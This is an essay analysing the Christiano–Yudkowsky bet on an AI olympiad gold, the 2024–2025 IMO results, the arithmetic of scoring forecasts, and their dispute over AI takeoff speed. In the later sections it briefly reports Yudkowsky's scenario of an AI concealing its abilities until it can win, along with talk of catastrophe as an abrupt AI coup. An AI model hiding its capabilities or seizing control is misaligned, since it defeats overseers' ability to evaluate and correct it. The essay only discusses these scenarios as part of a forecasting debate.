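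If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If none did, it would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit for Christiano. An observer was therefore likely to learn very little from the bet. By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain, on average, only about a twentieth of a bit of evidence for his view.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second multiplies them by about 2.3, or 1.2 bits. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

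Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 more sensible, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them and was imperfect evidence about their underlying models of the world. The factor of two, or one bit, is an exact score for the two forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the two views of takeoff because the forecasts were only loosely connected to those views.

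### Silver in 2024

The first serious result came in July 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof, which solved three of the four solved problems, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero. The language model proposes steps and a search tries them out. AlphaProof then trains on each proof that passes the check, which helps it solve harder problems. Google DeepMind first used another model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof to train on. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on its own variations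 of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

This looks a lot like the trick Yudkowsky had expected, since AlphaZero uses the combination of networks and search that had worked in Go. But the systems did not meet the terms. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Christiano had also said in 2022 that a bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit, because Christiano considered that result fairly likely, at maybe 20%.

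AlphaProof did solve problem 6, an algebra question that was the hardest for human contestants, only five of whom got it right out of 609. But problem 3 was combinatorics, so it counts as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and neither system solved it or the other combinatorics problem. As he intended, the rule picked out the kind of question that was still difficult for machines, even though more students solved problem 3 than problem 6.

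### Gold in 2025

A year later two companies reached the gold threshold of 35 points. OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday in July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its own the following Monday. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google's model had solved five problems perfectly within the time limit. OpenAI's model solved the same five, and neither model solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics question.

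| | 2024, Google DeepMind | 2025, Google DeepMind | 2025, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (out of 42) | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Time taken | Up to three days for one problem | Within 4.5 hours a day | Within 4.5 hours a day |
| Language of the proofs | Lean, after translation by hand | English | English |
| Graders | Two prominent mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists |
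| Hardest problem under Christiano's rule | Problem 3, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved |

The companies had completely changed their method by 2025, when both systems were language models that read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary prose. Google had trained its model further on mathematical reasoning, given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints, and let it follow many lines of thought in parallel. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said his team had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and no method specific to the task. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access.

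Outsiders could verify the answers more easily than the conditions under which the models produced them. The olympiad's organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but they did not examine the model or how Google had run it. OpenAI arranged its own grading but published the proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that a team of students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them several days, rewrote the questions, let them work together or submitted only their best attempts. Tao declined to comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their method before the contest.

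### Settling the bet

Christiano had addressed most of these worries beforehand. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, he explained how he would judge the 2025 contest. An AI could produce many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, or adjust its system after seeing the questions. Only complete solutions counted. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he did not want to quibble over whether a solution deserved six points or seven.

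He also had to settle a disagreement about dates. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while the written terms required a system that existed before the olympiad. Christiano said he would have given a probability of about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. At 10%, a win would have earned Yudkowsky about 0.7 bits instead of one. The July results met the stricter condition, so the difference didn't matter.

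The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation. The bet covered no olympiad after 2025, so the 2026 results do not affect it.

Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not clear cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. This describes Christiano's reasoning fairly. Christiano wrote on the market page that he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics, and neither model solved problem 6. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's forecast about it can't count against him. Both gave probabilities for a gold medal, and Yudkowsky won his one bit on that question.

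He had some luck, because problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was unusually easy in 2025. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. One rating of olympiad difficulty put five of the six problems at medium or below, for the first time in 20 years. With a normal problem 3, the models might have scored only 28 points, as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had. In 2022, Christiano had worried that developers would get four attempts, one of which might well fall in an easy year.

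Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave two reasons for his error. He thought the main one was that public progress in AI mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also overestimated how hard the problems were, which made his early figures too low. He considered this mistake common among people judging their own field, and he had corrected much of it within a week, without any news about AI.

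### What other forecasters expected

Christiano was not unusually pessimistic. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other topics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall.

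The experts were more accurate about AI than the superforecasters. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave an olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which gave him an advantage of 2.8 bits over them, nearly three times his advantage over Christiano.

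Few people made much better forecasts. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, though Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. Wei recalled that in 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

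### Speed or discontinuity

The result shows that AI mathematics advanced faster than Christiano and most forecasters expected. It is evidence for a discontinuity only if a gold medal by 2025 was more likely in a world heading for one than in a gradual world with equally fast progress. Christiano doubted in advance that the bet could distinguish these two worlds. He wrote that it had little to do with trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He added that it had little to do with smooth progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving, or with heavy investment in valuable technology, because theorem proving made little money. He and Yudkowsky also favoured similar methods for theorem proving.

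He had promised to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won a gold medal, because that would suggest that engineering effort and people's choices limit progress more than the slow growth of models does. If so, AI could improve very quickly in a neglected area once somebody tried. A fast takeoff could happen this way, but by 2025 olympiad mathematics was no longer neglected. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, were all working on it.

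AI systems also reached gold in visible stages. Google DeepMind's score rose by seven points in a year, from just below the gold threshold to exactly on it. In 2025 two rival labs solved the same five problems and announced it within days, which is what Christiano would expect in a crowded field. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already performing at this level. Two months before the olympiad, Google had reported that an earlier version of its model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American national olympiad.

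The case for a jump rests on the change of method. Until then, language models had been much better at problems with a numerical answer than at writing proofs. A researcher at OpenAI recalled that about 15 months earlier the company's GPT-4o model had scored 12% on the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers. Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, said the gold medal had surprised many people inside the company. In *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems* (2025), Luong said the small rise in score hid a "big paradigm shift". A plot of what general language models could prove without tools would rise much more steeply than a plot of the best score by any AI. As with EfficientZero, the size of the jump depends on the measure, and the bet used the smoother one, since it allowed any kind of system.

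The tournament's participants also underestimated how well language models would do on ordinary benchmarks, including MATH and the MMLU exam. They expected AI progress in general to be slower than it was, and the olympiad looks like another case of the same error, so fast progress explains the result better than a discontinuity does. Perhaps a small part of Yudkowsky's bit should count towards a discontinuity, but Christiano's planned move to 50% seems too large for a result that followed a silver medal the year before.

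Yudkowsky had seen the difficulty in 2021. When he described his scenario for 2024, he asked whether Christiano would think it contradicted his own view. He could imagine Christiano explaining that earlier programs had used small models with little money behind them, so of course a model a hundred times larger could win gold.

The outcome better supports another claim Yudkowsky made in the same thread. He said that people can rarely tell that an achievement is more than about two years away, and that sceptics keep saying "not yet" until it has almost happened. Christiano replied that four years was a relatively short horizon, though he expected to become less confident as programs came closer to the challenge. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for an AI gold medal, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Just before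 the 2025 contest, Manifold traders still put the chance of gold at 45%.

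## Why so few bets were made

The olympiad bet was the only formal one to come out of ten days of discussion in September and a long exchange of public comments in November. When the two men found that they disagreed about the olympiad, Yudkowsky said that a large rise in world output would be an early sign that Christiano was right, and that a quick success at the olympiad would be an early sign in favor of his own view. He called these two signs a "pretty bare portfolio". Christiano had offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology and to let Yudkowsky pick, so a lack of subjects doesn't explain why they made so few bets.

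### Both men extended the same trends

Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that his and Christiano's accounts of AI progress differed only at the end. Both men knew the research on superforecasters, and both would predict the next few years by extending a straight-line trend wherever they had one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each also thought his own view fitted the present so well that he could simply look up the data. In the late-September transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation with Christiano, Cotra, Shulman and Bensinger, Yudkowsky imagined complaining that Christiano, without the data, would have expected fewer broken trends. Christiano would complain in turn that Yudkowsky ought to expect more. Yudkowsky suggested that betting would be easier if neither could see the graphs. Someone would give them a measure's values for 2010 and 2011, and they would forecast from that single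 year of change. But they would also have to know nothing else about the subject, which he admitted was hard to arrange.

Cotra suggested looking for questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, since Christiano had said he would bet against them. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would give Christiano credit for beating them even on questions where Yudkowsky himself had no forecast. He wouldn't promise to take the superforecasters' side, because they had failed to foresee AlphaGo. Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters published forecasts about machine learning, and Shulman pointed them to a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. After lunch, Yudkowsky thought they had jumped to betting too early and proposed working backwards from the end of the world instead.

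Shared trends explain why the two men had the same best guess about most quantities, but not why they had no bets on how likely a trend was to break. Christiano argued in November that a gradualist should give a higher probability than Yudkowsky would to any trend staying smooth if somebody expects it to, so naming such trends should be enough to find bets.

### Money against new abilities

The lines Christiano named were mostly about industry. He thought Yudkowsky would underestimate how much spending on AI would grow and overestimate DeepMind's lead over its rivals. He also expected almost all profits from AI to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years earlier. Yudkowsky said he cared much less than Christiano about things like the amount of money invested in Intel, and had never really tried to become an expert on them. He was interested in AI becoming able to do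 something new.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find common ground in two products. One was machine translation, which Christiano guessed was worth about $100 million a year and would come closer to doubling each year than to growing tenfold. Yudkowsky thought adoption might jump but was unsure whether anyone could charge much for translation, so he asked whether Christiano also expected the number of users to rise gradually. Christiano did, but he thought users were even harder to define than revenue.

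They came close to a second bet on the other product, romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if they earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI had what he called freedom of the road. He then worried that existing self-driving technology might earn $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche, and that chatbots might already have passed $1 billion in China. Christiano asked what freedom of the road meant and suggested measuring robotaxi revenue, but they did not agree on terms. A bet would have tested their views on regulation and social habits as much as on AI, since Christiano expected changing attitudes to determine how fast the chatbots spread.

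This stemmed from a disagreement about whether ordinary economic data had any bearing on AGI. Shulman thought it did, arguing that thousands or millions of people contribute to technology and that their many discoveries average out into fairly steady progress. To him, an algorithm that suddenly made AI far better, with no weaker predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle" on top of the acceleration he already expected from AI improving itself. Yudkowsky thought of AGI as something that happens one day, not as the culmination of earlier products. Revenue figures could therefore change Christiano's mind about takeoff much more easily than Yudkowsky's.

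### Milestones that nobody could define in advance

The new abilities that interested Yudkowsky were hard to write into the terms of a bet. On 24 September Christiano predicted that an attempt to do so would end without a jump in any measure that people were already tracking. Yudkowsky would point to new applications that nobody had considered before, which would look to him like a small version of AGI arriving out of nowhere, and Christiano would reply that they weren't worth much.

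Christiano judged whether an event was important enough to count by how much money it was worth. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its annual profit then went from nothing to $1 billion, but he would find it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. This is a usable definition of a jump, but Yudkowsky didn't predict jumps of that kind. He expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop a new system from earning much, even if it was powerful enough to end the world. Christiano said at the end of the first night that learning this was his main update from the conversation. Yudkowsky's expectation removed most of the differences that would have been easy to specify, because money was Christiano's only general measure of how much people cared about an advance.

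### Knowledge of the subject

A bet can also depend on who knows more about the field. Christiano's forecast for the olympiad doubled, from 4% to 8%, after he looked up old problems and medal thresholds. That change had nothing to do with takeoff, yet it was the same factor of two that still separated his 8% from Yudkowsky's 16%. If he hadn't looked them up, a win for Yudkowsky would have counted as two bits of evidence instead of one.

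Inside knowledge causes a similar problem. Christiano said that a forecast about AI depends heavily on which problems the laboratories plan to attempt. He said he was trying to ignore whatever he knew about their plans, but that he had an incentive to use it and nobody had any particular reason to trust him. Missing information also made past cases hard to use. He thought that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was probably a bigger jump than the transformer, but he didn't know how many people had worked on the earlier methods. By his own account of crowded fields, he needed that number to judge how surprising the jump was.

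### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky's most confident predictions concerned events just before or after AI took over, when winning a bet would do him little good. Christiano joked that by then he would already have all the credit he needed. Yudkowsky replied that in some sad scenarios it would help slightly if Christiano declared him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but expected everything to be clearer by then with or without a bet.

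Yudkowsky had tentatively guessed that AGI would kill everyone before anyone sold fully self-driving cars commercially. One commenter proposed betting him that at least a month would pass between the first such car and the end of the world. Yudkowsky could win only if everyone died within that month, which would leave nobody to record his win. When a bet is for money, the optimist can pay the pessimist in advance and get the money back with interest if the world survives. But Christiano and Yudkowsky were mainly betting for credibility, and observers can't give someone credit for a correct prediction before the event happens.

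### How little a bet at modest odds can show

Even without these obstacles, one or two more bets would not have settled much. Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to find an event that he thought was 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought was 25% likely. He wanted to start with small differences and build up a portfolio.

The olympiad figures show how slowly small differences add up. A gold medal was worth one bit to Yudkowsky, and the lack of one would have been worth 0.131 bits to Christiano. The average gain depends on whose probability is correct:

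- If it is Christiano's 8%, he gains on average 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.0407 bits.
- If it is Yudkowsky's 16%, he gains on average 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.0498 bits.

Someone who starts with no preference needs log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, to reach odds of 10 to 1. Dividing this by the average gain per question gives about 82 questions in the first case and 67 in the second. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts, including two that Christiano used as examples.

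| The two forecasts | Average bits per question if the lower is right | Average bits per question if the higher is right | Questions needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 0.041 | 0.050 | 67 to 82 |
| 4% and 12% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 42 to 58 |
| 5% and 20% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 16 to 25 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 4 |

These are averages, so luck would still matter. After 82 questions at 8% and 16%, the total would have about a 12% chance of favouring Yudkowsky even if Christiano's probabilities were exactly right. The questions would also have to be independent, and most questions about AI are not. A year of fast progress would probably bring surprises in mathematics, programming and translation together, so 80 questions might contain no more information than 20 independent ones.

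Christiano had done a smaller version of this calculation in November. He imagined eight bets on events to which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. He said he would gain a factor of 2 if none of the events happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did. The first figure is correct, since (0.96/0.88)^8 is 2.0. The second is slightly low, because one event happening triples the odds in Yudkowsky's favour and the other seven not happening multiplies them by (0.88/0.96)^7, or 0.54, which gives 1.6.

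| Events that happen, out of eight | Probability if Christiano is right | Probability if Yudkowsky is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 3.5% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |
| Three or more | 0.3% | 6% | About 20 for Yudkowsky |

They managed to make only one bet, and even eight would most likely have changed an observer's odds by a factor of two or less. Strong evidence was possible only if at least two of the surprises occurred, which had only a 25% chance even by Yudkowsky's figures.

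### Betting or publishing forecasts

The two men also disagreed about who should first name a question to bet on. Christiano said that he had offered to bet on anything largely out of frustration that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprised people like him. He thought that anyone who believes a way of reasoning fails in practice should be able to name a future question on which it will fail. He could accept that they agreed about everything observable before AGI, but in that case neither should claim that recent history had proved him right. Yudkowsky retreated to a milder complaint. He said that when he tried to reason as Christiano did, he got poor explanations of past events and couldn't see why the method predicted one thing and not another.

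In November Yudkowsky asked Christiano to write up his own view of the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed with part of it, they would have something to bet on. If he didn't, Christiano could still earn credit by being right. Yudkowsky thought he could do the same in macroeconomics by publishing claims that contradicted popular opinion, even if nobody argued with him at the time. He gave Dario Amodei, formerly head of research at OpenAI, as an example of someone who had earned credit this way, by predicting that larger models would keep improving. Christiano had said only after GPT-3 came out that it was close to what he expected. Yudkowsky was writing his own account of the next five years, on the assumption that the world would begin to end in 2025, but he said he had been too tired to finish long pieces. In September he had considered letting Christiano or Shulman choose the investments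 in his $6,000 retirement account, so that he would notice if their way of thinking produced amazing results.

Christiano replied that his predictions all felt boring to him, and that a list of them would be useless without something to compare them with. If he thought crazy things happened rarely and Yudkowsky thought they happened all the time, he wanted Yudkowsky to say 20% where he would say 5%. If none of five such events happened, Christiano would gain some credit, because that outcome would be about 2.4 times as likely under his forecasts as under Yudkowsky's. But if he published 20 forecasts alone and two of the unlikely events occurred, he wouldn't know what to conclude.

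The arithmetic supports Christiano. Suppose he had given each of the 20 events a 5% chance, and two of them happened. That result would favour him by about 1.4 to 1 if Yudkowsky would have given each event 20%, but would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.2 to 1 if Yudkowsky's figure were 15%. An observer therefore needs to know Yudkowsky's number to tell whose view gained support.

Yudkowsky's procedure, in which Christiano publishes a list of predictions, can show whether Christiano forecasts well, but not whether he forecasts better than Yudkowsky. Christiano can write the list without an opponent's cooperation, and an observer can compare it with Metaculus or a simple extrapolation. To compare the two men, both would have had to give probabilities for the same questions, ideally chosen by somebody else, which is roughly what Cotra had offered to arrange in September.

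Irritation made it harder to agree on bets. Christiano admitted he wasn't sure betting was a good use of their time, and that he had been wrong to claim a moral advantage for offering to bet. He said he had found Yudkowsky's comments on "Takeoff Speeds" condescending and wanted a clean way to show that Yudkowsky was more wrong than right.

### The later argument over who was unwilling

Other people continued the dispute after the conversations ended. When Yudkowsky claimed to have come off better than Hanson in their debate, a commenter called Jotto objected that a forecasting record consists of scored probabilities, and accused Yudkowsky of deliberately keeping his statements too loose to score. Rob Bensinger replied that almost nobody in the field met this standard and that applying it only to Yudkowsky was unfair. When another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had ever admitted a specific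 error, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

Bensinger also doubted that more forecasts would have told people much. He estimated that a hundred old predictions about narrow AI benchmarks from each influential person would provide perhaps 1 to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. But he and Yudkowsky believed that machine learning progress is hard to predict, so they would change their minds considerably if somebody predicted it extremely well for several years. This makes Yudkowsky's request for a five-year forecast look less like an evasion, because a good enough forecast from Christiano would have counted against Yudkowsky.

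A researcher who posts as TurnTrout later complained that people rarely bet on the risks of AI. He had tried and failed to agree on a bet with Nate Soares, and he thought Christiano had made very little progress with Yudkowsky. He considered the olympiad bet weak and unrelated to the real dispute, but praised Christiano for being so willing to bet.

Bensinger said this was not an honest summary. He argued that Yudkowsky had never claimed to know how AI would develop from year to year, only where it would end up. Christiano had claimed to know the path, so Yudkowsky had repeatedly asked him for a list of concrete predictions and was willing to bet, at least weakly, against the list as a whole. Yudkowsky had also spent many hours looking for questions they could bet on, although he was more interested in understanding the disagreement. Bensinger thought both men had made an admirable effort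 to accommodate each other.

TurnTrout was largely unpersuaded. He agreed that Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time on the search but would give no credit for it, because a community that rewards people for appearing to try encourages them to talk at length and commit to nothing. He thought Christiano would have taken all the risk under Bensinger's proposal, while Yudkowsky judged the results against a standard in his own head. He wanted to see probabilities and resolution criteria for both men. He said he would have found it more convincing if Bensinger had named a bet that Yudkowsky was willing to make and Christiano refused.

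Christiano turned down one bet in the September discussion, on the income of OpenAI's Codex. But Yudkowsky would have won it if Codex had failed to make money, so the refusal is weak evidence about Christiano's willingness to bet. TurnTrout is right that Yudkowsky seldom gave a probability without prompting, though he did give figures for the Riemann hypothesis and the olympiad. The olympiad forecast became a contract within a few months because Christiano wrote out the terms. Neither man wrote out terms for chatbots and self-driving cars, or for Christiano's claim that no single innovation would soon be worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, though they already knew they disagreed on these subjects.

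## Whether a discontinuity view may decline to forecast intermediate trends

Rob Bensinger defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the path to AGI is a lot harder to predict than the endpoint. If that is right, Yudkowsky could decline to answer most of Christiano's questions without being evasive. But then ordinary events on the way to AGI would be no evidence for his view, and Yudkowsky did not always accept that.

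### Knowing the end without the route

Some outcomes are easier to forecast than the steps that lead to them. Suppose a chess player faces an opponent rated 800 points higher. By the Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score is about 99%. A spectator can confidently predict the winner but not the twentieth move, because the stronger player wins in nearly every way the game could go.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which separates easy predictions from hard ones. They think it is easy to predict that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, but hard to predict when somebody will build it. Similarly, people who understood the physics could foresee a flight to the Moon long before they could predict its date.

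In a conversation with Christiano on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky used a different picture, comparing AI to something climbing out of the atmosphere. He was confident mainly about what happens once it is above the turbulence. Before that, he expected things to get choppier for a while, and so harder to forecast than they were in 2021. He was certain that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would be enough for a fast takeoff, but he was less sure the further below that level an AI was. He warned people not to mistake this uncertainty for knowledge that AI must get that far before it can take off.

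Yudkowsky did forecast some intermediate trends. He thought some processes return to their trend even when something discontinuous happens inside them, which was one reason he expected world output to stay on trend until the end. This is a definite prediction that contradicts Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky declined to forecast where he had no such mechanism to reason from, as with Codex's income.

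Yudkowsky also argued that, of the two of them, Christiano was claiming to know more. The day after their first conversation, he used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something knowable that few people know yet. For Christiano to be right, Yudkowsky wrote, the route to AGI must contain no secret that lets somebody spend $1 billion on the key technique before anyone else has spent $100 million. He could imagine such a world, and he granted that the first route to AGI might go through a technology that was already profitable, but he would not accept this as the default and asked how Christiano could know it.

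One commenter replied that a gradual takeoff rules out only a single enormous secret and could include many medium-sized ones, each worth perhaps $1 billion and discovered by different people. That is a fairer statement of Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it applies equally to him, because someone who doesn't know whether the route contains an enormous secret has no reason to be confident that it does.

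### The jump is part of the route

The chess comparison does less to defend Yudkowsky's view than it first appears to, because Christiano agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said about the outcome. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that AI would eventually be wildly superhuman, that people would have very little chance of controlling an incredibly powerful AI that was not aligned with them, and that a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. He also thought most people greatly overestimate the time between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable. He expected it to be years, with a real chance of only months.

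Christiano mainly rejected Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains, and especially in hard thresholds. Predicting sharp gains means forecasting the last part of the path of AI progress, so anyone who thinks that path is too hard to forecast should also be unsure about a discontinuity.

Yudkowsky answered that his main conclusion did not depend on a jump in AI progress. In his September 2021 commentary, he imagined a company selling superhuman translation for six months before AGI, and an AI that doubles world output in four years by persuading voters to allow open borders and more housing. He argued that everyone would still die in either case. On this argument, catastrophe is predictable in the same way as the result of the chess game, because nearly every route leads to it.

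Christiano disagreed because he thought events along the way would affect the outcome. He expected researchers to learn a lot about aligning AI from experiments on weaker systems. He also thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He accepted that this wouldn't solve the problem. But if what people learn in the intermediate years changes their chances of success, someone who claims to know little about those years can't be nearly certain of the outcome.

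Christiano also tried to draw predictions about those years from Yudkowsky's own scenarios. In one, an AI conceals its abilities until it can win. Christiano replied that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular nanotechnology.

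Another prediction concerns the order of events. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions in other fields. If AI made superhuman contributions to several sciences for years before any rapid self-improvement, that would count against that order. A forecaster can predict the order of events without giving dates, so not knowing the dates is a poor reason to decline to predict the order.

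### Credit for ordinary events

Christiano said during the search for bets that if the two views agree about everything before AGI, neither man can claim ordinary events as support.

Yudkowsky had written that "Takeoff Speeds" persuaded the sort of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. He thought Hanson's expectation of smooth progress had been refuted. But these events are evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's only if they were less likely under Christiano's, and neither man had written down a probability for them beforehand.

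A critic who makes no forecasts can still show that someone else forecast badly. If Hanson had published a 1% chance of a program like AlphaGo by 2016, its arrival would have been a clear failure for Hanson but not a success for Yudkowsky, who had also failed to foresee it. It would have been even weaker evidence against Christiano, whose reasons for expecting smooth progress differed from Hanson's.

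Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky's position was as neutral as it sounded. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that anything could happen with Codex's income, and thought Yudkowsky should therefore be surprised each time "the boring thing" happened. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what Yudkowsky means by not knowing.

### A model of trend breaks

Suppose each year a measure of AI progress either continues its trend or breaks upward. A gradualist puts the chance of a break at 3% each year, and someone who expects a discontinuity puts it at 10%. Both think the years are independent. These invented figures are enough to illustrate how the evidence adds up.

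The gradualist gives five smooth years a probability of 0.97^5, or 86%, and the opponent gives them 0.90^5, or 59%. Five smooth years therefore favour the gradualist by about 1.45 to 1, or just over half a bit. A break in any one year favours the opponent by 0.10/0.03, or 3.3 to 1. If one of the five years has a break and the other four are smooth, the full record still favours the opponent by about 2.5 to 1.

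With these forecasts, about 16 smooth years offset the evidence from one break, so the discontinuity view gains on the gradualist view over time only if breaks come more often than about once in 17 years. Ten independent trends that all stayed smooth for five years would favour the gradualist view by about 42 to 1, though real trends in AI are far from independent.

The result depends heavily on the yearly probability that the person who expects a discontinuity assigns to a break. In the table, the gradualist always assigns a break a 3% probability.

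| Yearly chance of a break given by the opponent | After five smooth years | After a break in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | No evidence either way | No evidence either way |
| 10% | 1.45 to 1 for the gradualist | 3.3 to 1 for the opponent |
| 50% | 27 to 1 for the gradualist | 17 to 1 for the opponent |

Taken literally, "who knows" means giving a break even odds, as in the last row. That is a bold forecast, and anyone who makes it loses heavily when nothing unusual happens. Christiano's complaint would then be correct. But a person can also admit ignorance by adopting whatever forecast a sensible outsider would make, as in the first row. This person loses nothing in smooth years but also gains nothing from AlphaGo, however large a jump it was.

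A reader commenting on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* took roughly the position in the first row. He expected gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence. He thought some new way of generating much better training data might disrupt the gradual part, but that it would then probably be enough to reach AGI as well. Someone who believes this can publish the same forecasts as a gradualist for every year until the jump, so he doesn't need to decline to forecast intermediate trends.

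Yudkowsky's statements fit different rows. His statement that he and Christiano would both extend straight lines is close to the first. His claim that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had embarrassed people who expected smooth progress requires the second. Either position is reasonable, but he has to choose one before seeing what happens. If he says 3% whenever the years turn out smooth and 10% whenever there is a break, he can never lose, and he will claim a factor of 3.3 in his favor each time a break occurs. Even if the gradualist's 3% is right, there is a 46% chance of at least one break in 20 years, which would appear to vindicate Yudkowsky.

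The model leaves out the final jump to AGI. Years of smooth progress are evidence about that jump only if it has the same causes as ordinary breaks in trend, and Yudkowsky could argue that it doesn't. He said, for instance, that the decisive technology might at first show no big jump on existing tasks, then improve much faster on tasks that few people had been measuring. But he also used the Wright Flyer, the atomic bomb and AlphaGo as precedents for AGI. If a break in Go makes a final jump more likely, years without breaks must make it less likely.

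An observer can also test a prediction of the final jump by waiting, but the test is weak and works only if the prediction is dated. If one person gives the jump a 5% chance each year and another gives it 1%, ten years without one favour the second person's forecast by about 1.5 to 1.

### What earlier forecasts can show

When someone makes few forecasts about the coming years, observers tend to look at their older ones. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected several of Yudkowsky's past forecasts that he thought were dramatic and overconfident. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky.

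- In an essay he last updated in 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, in the debate with Hanson, he described a small team that finds some deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement".

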